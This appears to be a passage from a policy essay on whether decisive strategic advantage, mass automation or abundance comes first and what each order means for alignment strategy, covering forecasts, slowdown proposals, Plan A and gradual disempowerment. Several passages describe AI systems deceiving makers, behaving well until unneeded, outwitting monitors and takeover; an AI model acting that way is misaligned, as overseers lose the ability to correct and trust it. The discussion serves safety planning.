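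An Anthropic survey seems to give the opposite answer. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that only 5% of American workers think AI will be capable of at least 80% of their current job by 2030, while most of Anthropic's staff think it will be capable of that much of theirs. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore differ mostly about what AI will be able to do.

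Both findings could be right, because Karger and colleagues mostly measured disagreement among experts, while the Anthropic survey compared two very different groups. Those two groups were also answering about different jobs. Someone who writes code can reasonably expect AI to take over more of their work by 2030 than a nurse can.

None of these surveys asked about a decisive advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* came closest, asking foreign policy experts who would have the most advanced AI in 2035. The experts disagreed about almost everything, although nearly all thought governments were failing to keep up with AI.

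### Who has been wrong, and in which direction?

Most recent forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

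Todd himself underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

The forecasters' largest miss was in mathematics. In the 2024 round of the survey of AI researchers, introduced in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

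The expert panel also seems to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and METR announced a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2030. Even if the length doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

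Forecasters have sometimes done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for simple computer tasks was 60%, and the result was about 73%. Only the cybersecurity forecast was far off, 20 points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 participants. One of his worst forecasts overestimated progress on a test of AI research skills.

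Many of the misses also share a cause. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate. The forecasters who published in November 2026 had already seen the faster trend, so it would be a mistake to move every current forecast earlier just because the old ones were too late.

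*AI 2027* has done well by this standard. Todd reports an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which would push its date for superintelligence from the end of 2027 to between spring 2028 and spring 2029. But Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speedup of AI research by AI is about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule, so the delay could disappear.

### Do the same errors affect growth forecasts?

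Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

They did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So one could argue that economists understand growth well, even if they keep underestimating the technology.

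But their growth forecasts have hardly been tested yet. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than 0.1% of it. A forecaster could have been wrong about AI revenue by a factor of two and still have predicted growth almost perfectly. The forecasts that matter for the order of events are for 2030 and 2050, so nobody can score them yet.

If a forecaster is wrong about when AI will be able to do most work, their date for an economic boom may also be wrong, depending on what causes the delay between the two. Suppose an economist expected that AI in 2040 and the boom in 2055. If the AI arrives in 2028 and firms still need 15 years to reorganise around it, the boom comes in 2043. But if the boom depends mostly on new power stations and changes in the law, which wouldn't happen sooner just because AI came early, it might still not come until 2055. The world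 would then have very capable AI for 27 years before the boom, rather than 15, giving someone much longer to gain a decisive advantage first.

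## What would each order mean for alignment strategy?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, even when nobody can check the systems' work. The order of the three events affects how much time researchers have, what resources they get and whether anyone in power listens to them.

| First event | Warning | Who has bargaining power | Resources for safety work | Pressure to race |
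| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive advantage | Almost none from the economy | A few AI companies and governments | Very capable AI researchers, but perhaps only months to use them | Very strong, because coming second may mean losing everything |
| Mass automation | Years of visible job losses | Workers and voters at first, then the owners of machines | Plenty of AI labour, and public money if governments tax the machines | Strong, because firms and countries that hold back lose business |
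| Abundance | Probably the longest | Depends on who owns the new wealth | The most money | Could be weaker, but rivals could also afford a bigger contest |

### If the advantage comes first

If a decisive strategic advantage came first, one actor or an AI system could become too strong to stop before most voters noticed anything alarming in their own lives. Safety researchers therefore couldn't wait for an economic boom before starting work, or count on the public to demand it. Bargaining power would belong to the people who run the leading AI companies, their most important staff and the officials who can regulate them.

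They would also have to decide quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speedup in technology to everyone being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If the 20th century had gone ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Governments are slow even at the normal pace. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

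Rivals would be tempted to skip safety work. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* explains that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so a state may race even if it thinks a catastrophe is likely. If its rival will race anyway, holding back removes only part of the danger and adds the risk of defeat. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify as AI gets closer to human level. The temptation is weaker if each side can see that the other is holding back, so most plans for slowing down rely on inspections.

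### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers couldn't have learned much from them about preventing either. He considers current models far more informative, and expects that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

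His plan starts with outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that he expects a ban on uses such as making biological weapons to be the easiest of these agreements and a full pause to be the hardest.

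They also quote critics. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary cooperation between countries "highly unrealistic". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few companies from one country would write the rules, with an exemption from competition law. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution points out that companies control the evaluators' access as long as it is voluntary.

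In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* how much such rules would delay AI development. If the longer waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day waiting period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs.

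In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, so the 14-day waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks.

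Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would wait longer for its benefits. They disagree partly over how hard alignment is. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so no country could safely do it alone.

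Even a one-year slowdown could use up a lead of a few months. But Kokotajlo argues that Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too. If he is right, the United States could slow down on its own for longer than its lead suggests, though probably not for a decade.

### Guarding the models and using them for safety research

A slowdown would achieve much less if a rival stole the model. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the weights. The thief could then use the model while the company was still testing it. Better security would protect the time a company has to be careful, but it would also slow researchers, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice unsafe practices.

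Companies also hope to make better use of the time by having AI do alignment research. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo doubted that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade. But he thought a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might do it in a few years. They would do 100 billion years of thinking per calendar year, although many experiments would still have to wait for chips.

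The AI systems doing the research would have to be honest, and people may not be able to tell whether they are. A system that knows its aims differ from its makers' could behave well until it no longer needed to. Human researchers usually fix a technology by watching it fail, but they might discover this kind of failure only after losing control. Kokotajlo also expects that companies will have to stop and redo some training runs on the way to superintelligence, which is one reason he thinks a few months won't be enough.

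AI systems don't have to be fully trustworthy to be useful. People can check a proof or rerun an experiment even if they distrust the system that produced it. They can also keep the systems in secure data centres and have other AI systems monitor them. Relying on untrusted systems becomes riskier as they get better at deceiving their monitors, so the best time to use AI for safety research may be after it becomes a good researcher and before it can outwit its supervisors. In a fast takeoff, that period could be very short.

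### Plan A would change the order

Kokotajlo thinks it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario he and his colleagues published in July 2026, describes how this could happen. It is built around a proposal called Plan A, and they present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and nobody builds it until 2040. Machines take over most paid work in the meantime. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans still have jobs, and most people are extremely rich.

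The plan has four principles: buy time, publish all AI research, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. Publishing research would let safety experts everywhere study it and help other companies and countries catch up with the leader. Users' conversations with AI would stay private.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both could audit. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them.

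In the mid-2030s, companies would pause development once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. Around 2040, once people were very confident that the AI systems were aligned, they would give the systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. The plan therefore comes close to deliberately granting AI systems a decisive advantage, after economic abundance and mass automation.

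Waiting too long would also be dangerous. Arms agreements often collapse, and better chips would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. If the deal failed after several years, the two countries might race with 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo would therefore have them destroy the data centres built since the agreement. Each side would put its new data centres where the other could easily reach them, such as Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

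Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with interests of their own. He also thinks vulnerable data centres could encourage an attack, because a government that expected to lose its own might seize or destroy its rival's first, perhaps after a false alarm. Nuclear submarines create less of this pressure because they are hard to find.

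The planners give their proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, it would carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. But parts of it could be useful on their own. Rodriguez and Cox mention a rule that would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. This would push AI into ordinary jobs sooner while slowing the research that could lead to a decisive advantage.

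### If mass automation comes first

Politicians couldn't ignore AI if millions of people had lost their jobs to it. But angry voters might demand laws that keep AI out of offices and hospitals, rather than more alignment research. Such laws would do little to slow research inside AI companies, so by delaying the use of AI, they could even shorten the time between mass automation and a decisive advantage.

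Workers would also lose bargaining power as machines replaced them. Dockworkers can close a port today by striking, but they couldn't if robots could unload the ships. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control this way even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need people to do the work. An employer has to offer wages that workers will accept, and a government that taxes those wages has a reason to keep the workers healthy and educated. If machines did the work and tax revenue came from their output, that reason would weaken.

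Competition would make the change hard to resist, because a firm that kept people in charge could lose customers to one that let AI make faster and cheaper decisions. Young people might stop training for a profession years before AI could fully replace it, which would leave employers even more dependent on machines. Companies that profited from automation could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, making it harder for voters to stop them.

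Economic growth could hide people's loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even basic necessities become unaffordable. This could happen after years of abundance, because a high income does little to protect people who can't influence the decisions they depend on.

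This would require a different kind of alignment work. An AI system could faithfully obey its owner and still help that owner replace workers or lobby for lower taxes. So Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to make individual systems safe and also to measure how much influence people still have and find ways to protect it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

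*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose influence. This is doubtful, because mass unemployment could cause riots or bring to power a government that restricts AI. A crisis might save people from gradual disempowerment, or it might give someone an excuse to seize power suddenly.

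People might also notice what was happening, especially if trustworthy AI advisers explained it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing isn't enough if every company and country loses by acting alone. This is a good reply when firms are left to compete, but it is less convincing when a government can apply the same rule to all of them, though competition between countries is harder to stop.

Another objection is that people can have political power without working. Pensioners, for example, do very well in many democracies, but those countries still depend on workers, so they may not show what would happen if nobody worked. Oil states are a closer comparison. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, while several Gulf monarchies pay for generous public services with oil money and give their citizens little say. This suggests that the institutions a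 country has before the money arrives matter a lot.

The early wave of job losses may be the best time for workers to act, because they could still strike and governments would still need their taxes. They could use that leverage to demand part ownership of the machines and stronger limits on dangerous research.

### If abundance comes first

Economic abundance could make rivals less willing to take risks. A country with cheap energy would have less reason to fight over oil, and rich citizens would have more to lose in a war. Safety work would also be easier to afford. If output grew tenfold, spending 1% of it on alignment would equal spending 10% of today's output.

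But governments could increase military spending just as easily. At 5% of the larger economy, it would equal half of everything the world produces today. Abundance doesn't remove rivalry over power, because power depends on who has more. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the United States growing at 150% a year while China grows at 100%. China's economy would double every year, but the Chinese government might feel more threatened than ever, because the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

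Sharing the windfall could reduce this danger. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If the winner takes everything, winning is worth 100 more than losing. If they agree that the winner will get 60 and the loser 40, winning is worth only 20 more, so both have less reason to cut corners on safety. The agreement would help most if they made it before either knew who was likely to win.

Under Plan A, American citizens receive a dividend linked to how much computing power the economy produces. It starts at $25,000 a year per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Other countries follow the safety rules in return for a share of the wealth, data centres on their own territory, and access to the AI systems.

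Sharing data centres may matter more than sharing money. Someone with a decisive advantage could stop paying a dividend, and the recipients might be unable to object. They would be harder to ignore if they owned some of the chips and factories. Sharing physical assets could also make it harder for anyone to gain a decisive advantage, but it would put powerful AI within reach of more governments, some of which might use it recklessly.

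### Which problems can wait?

People might reasonably leave many problems to future AI that is smarter than they are. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a problem can't wait if it will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, or if the chance to solve it will have passed by then. Work now can also be worthwhile if it would bring superintelligent help sooner, improve it, or change who can use it.

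People can't wait for aligned superintelligence to prevent AI takeover, because they must first solve the problem of aligning it. Agreements to share power are also urgent, because rivals may accept fair terms while nobody knows who will win, but once one is clearly ahead, it will have little reason to. Institutions that take years to change also need an early start.

Other problems can wait longer. People don't need to decide now how to divide up distant galaxies, but they may need to prevent anyone from claiming them before they do decide. The details of many treaties could also wait for AI diplomats, which could examine two rivals' secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything except the terms. But each rival would have to trust that the diplomats had forgotten, so governments would need to develop ways to check.

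More problems can be left for later if abundance comes first and AI is already giving good advice to many countries. If a decisive advantage comes first, its holder may control the best AI and have no interest in using it to answer anyone else's questions.

### What should trigger action?

Governments could decide to act when economic growth passes some level. Growth figures are hard to manipulate and most people understand them, but they arrive late. America's first official estimate of quarterly growth comes out about a month after the quarter ends, so on average it describes activity from two and a half months earlier. If AI were improving ten times as fast as today, that delay would equal more than two years of progress at the current pace.

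Unemployment figures come out monthly, but they can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A banking crisis would raise unemployment without any change in AI. AI could also reduce hiring without raising unemployment much if young people stayed at university instead of looking for work.

A trigger based on what AI can do should give an earlier warning. Anthropic has one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage growing risks. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects AI progress at the company at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. AI also has to be a plausible cause of the increase, rather than more chips or other resources.

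Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, given METR's finding that the company's progress has roughly doubled. But that finding is uncertain, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it. So even a numerical threshold can be disputed, and the company that would face the consequences of crossing it also decides whether it has been crossed.

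Limiting the computing power that companies use for research would avoid some of this argument, because inspectors can count chips more easily than measure capabilities. Lifland prefers such limits to blocking individual models that seem dangerous. But a fixed limit would also restrict harmless research, and clever researchers might make fast progress with fewer chips.

### When is it worth acting early?

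A simple rule can help in deciding whether to act now or wait for an economic signal. Let p be the chance that a decisive advantage comes before the signal, L the loss from having waited if it does, and c the loss from acting now. Acting now is worthwhile when pL is greater than c.

Suppose better security costs $20 billion, and delaying it would cause a $1 trillion loss if a decisive strategic advantage came first. If p is the probability that the advantage comes first, acting now is worthwhile when p is above 2%. A one-year slowdown that cost $400 billion and prevented the same loss would be worthwhile only if p were above 40%. Someone who puts p at 30% should therefore support the security but not the slowdown. People who disagree about the order of events can still agree on cheap precautions.

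The rule also shows the value of a good capability trigger. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the advantage comes before a boom, but only a 1% chance that it comes before AI reaches the capability threshold. The expected loss is then $300 billion from waiting for the boom, but $10 billion from waiting for the threshold. Putting off the $20 billion security programme until AI reached the threshold would be reasonable, if that still left enough time to complete it. If Cotra is right that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, this is no longer a reason to wait.

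The numbers are much harder to choose in real life. L should include only the loss that acting now would prevent. If one company paused and a more reckless rival overtook it, the pause might prevent nothing or make things worse. The harm from a slowdown also includes the deaths of patients waiting for treatments. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

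Comparing how much each precaution reduces the risk is better than treating human extinction as an infinite loss, which would make any precaution seem worthwhile at any price. The rule may also exaggerate the cost of acting early, since many precautions will be necessary eventually. If a company will have to spend the $20 billion on security within three years anyway, spending it now costs only the extra years of upkeep and the lost use of the money.

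### Measures that help in every order

Alignment research and security for model weights are useful whichever event comes first. Security could stop a rival from stealing a decisive lead, and it would also keep criminals from using the same AI to attack an automated power grid or a rich but fragile economy. Alignment research matters because people would need reliable AI whether it was running a company, a hospital or an army.

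Independent evaluators would help too, especially if they could report problems to the government without a company's permission. They could look for deceptive AI, weak security and secret attempts by staff to make a model loyal to themselves. Protecting whistleblowers would help expose some of the problems evaluators missed. Governments also need their own AI experts to understand these warnings and respond sensibly.

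Developing inspection equipment is another cheap precaution, even for people who doubt that the United States and China will make a deal. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander says the technology would take a year or two to get ready. If governments start only when they want an agreement, they may not be able to verify it in time.
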